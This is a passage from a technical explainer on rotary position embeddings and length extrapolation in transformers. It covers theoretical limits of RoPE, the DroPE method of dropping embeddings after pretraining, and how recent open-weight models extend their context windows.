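Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, found a similar trade-off in controlled experiments on small classifiers, not language models. They trained models with seven values of the rotary base on strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They measured the longest length up to which a model made no errors, averaged over five random seeds and three learning rates.

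| Question about the string | NoPE | Rotary, range over seven bases |
|---|---|---|
| Does it start with a? | 470.5 | 146.9–402.9 |
| Does it contain "ab"? | 92.9 | 46.1–61.9 |

A third question was whether the string ends with *a*, which requires only the nearest symbol. On this question, rotary embedding beat NoPE at six of the seven bases. The usual base of 10,000 was the worst of the seven both on this question and on the one about the first symbol.

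Jerad and colleagues prove that a rotary head can attend to the token a fixed distance back, but only up to a length that depends on the numerical precision. Suppose a head uses one pair of entries that turns by 1 radian per token. The score of a token n places from the target is then proportional to cos n. The target scores 1, but a token 44 places away scores 0.9998, because 44 radians is almost exactly seven full turns. At 710 places, the score differs from 1 by only about two billionths, so it rounds to 1 in 32-bit numbers. Using more pairs or larger scores allows longer inputs, but increasing the length further always adds new distances that can cause the same problem.

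Jerad and colleagues' proof assumes that the rotations never repeat exactly, whereas Qiao and colleagues' impossibility proof relies on them repeating. In Qiao and colleagues' proof, the model rounds the angles, while in Jerad and colleagues' proof it rounds only the result of the rotation.

If the angles do repeat, a head can tell where a position falls in the cycle. With a turn of 180 degrees per token, for example, it can distinguish odd from even positions. Rotary models with suitable repeating angles could tell whether a string of a's had even length, at every length up to 500. Ordinary rotary models failed to generalize with any base tested. A sinusoidal embedding with repeating angles also failed, although Jerad and colleagues prove that it can express the same languages as the rotary version with repeating angles.

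The results on "ab" are harder to explain. Finding "ab" requires checking a neighboring symbol, which rotary embedding should make easier, but every rotary model did worse than NoPE. However, the theorem leaves some entries of each query and key unrotated, while the experiments rotated all of them. Jerad and colleagues suggest that unrotated entries or mixed layers would improve long-context performance, but they did not test either.

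These findings are compatible with those of Singh and colleagues, whose models with rotary embeddings learned to copy a symbol from a fixed, short distance and could still do so on longer inputs. Performance on longer inputs suffers when the relevant symbol can be anywhere in the input.

### Dropping the embedding after pretraining

If rotary embedding helps training and harms extrapolation, a model could use it for only part of its training. Gelberg and colleagues call this method DroPE. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on 14 billion tokens with rotary embedding, then removed it from every layer and trained for 2 billion more tokens at the same input length. The model ended with the same perplexity as one that kept rotary embedding for all 16 billion tokens, and did better than one trained without it from the start.

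They then tested retrieval at twice the training length. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

| Model | Items for several keys | Item for one given key | All items for one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotary with YaRN, no further training | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0 | 1.1 |
| NoPE throughout | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Mixed rotary and NoPE layers | 5.2 | 25.6 | 20.6 |
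| DroPE | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

Rotary embedding, ALiBi and NoPE rank in the same order as they do in small models. The mixed model did no better than NoPE on any of the three tests, so its success at 8 billion parameters may depend on scale or on training with long inputs.

DroPE also works on models that are already trained. SmolLM, a model with 360 million parameters and a training length of 2,048 tokens, recovered over 95 percent of its original performance after less than 5 billion tokens of further training. Gelberg and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 20 billion more tokens. The resulting model averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, compared with 20.0 for the original model and 21.9 for the best rescaling method.

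The comparison gives DroPE a training advantage. The rescaled models had no further training, while the DroPE version of Llama 2 was trained on about 12 times as many further tokens as YaRN needed for its 16-fold extension. Those tokens came in short inputs, which take less compute to process, so the result shows that a model can improve on long documents without training on any, but not that DroPE beats YaRN with its usual fine-tuning.

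### Training length and context length in current models

In most of these experiments, models extrapolate to about twice the length of the longest training input. Some documents in the DroPE tests were more than 80 times as long as SmolLM's training inputs, but scores on the four document tasks were low, between 8 and 29. Larger context windows come mainly from training on longer inputs.

*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists how developers extended several open-weight models.

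| Model | Maximum length | Method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128k | YaRN |
| Qwen-3 | 128k | larger base, YaRN, attention in chunks |
| Gemma 3 | 128k | larger base, position interpolation, five windowed layers per full layer |
| SmolLM3 | 128k | larger base, YaRN, NoPE in some layers |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | NoPE in some layers, rescaled attention scores |

A model's maximum length is not necessarily the length it was trained on, as the YaRN model for 128k tokens illustrates. According to the survey, long texts made up 75 percent of the data used to extend Qwen-3's context. Henry and colleagues' experiments with small models support using many long texts, since longer training strings could help far more than additional short ones.

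Models from 2026 still use rotary embedding, though often not in every layer. Jerad and colleagues classify DeepSeek-V4 as a rotary model, and its developers present it as a step toward million-token contexts. Raschka, who writes guides to language-model design, names SmolLM3, Tiny Aya, Arcee Trinity and Sarvam 105B as typical models with NoPE in some layers. He adds that recent models rarely drop position embeddings altogether.

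Gemma 4 makes the division within each attention head. It keeps only the fastest quarter of the rotary frequencies and leaves the other entries unrotated, according to *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026). The models trained in that study use a simpler version in their full-attention layers, which applies rotary embedding to 64 entries with a base of only 100. Even the slowest pair then completes a turn in about 540 tokens, so training covers all its angles, and the researchers needed no rescaling for longer inputs.
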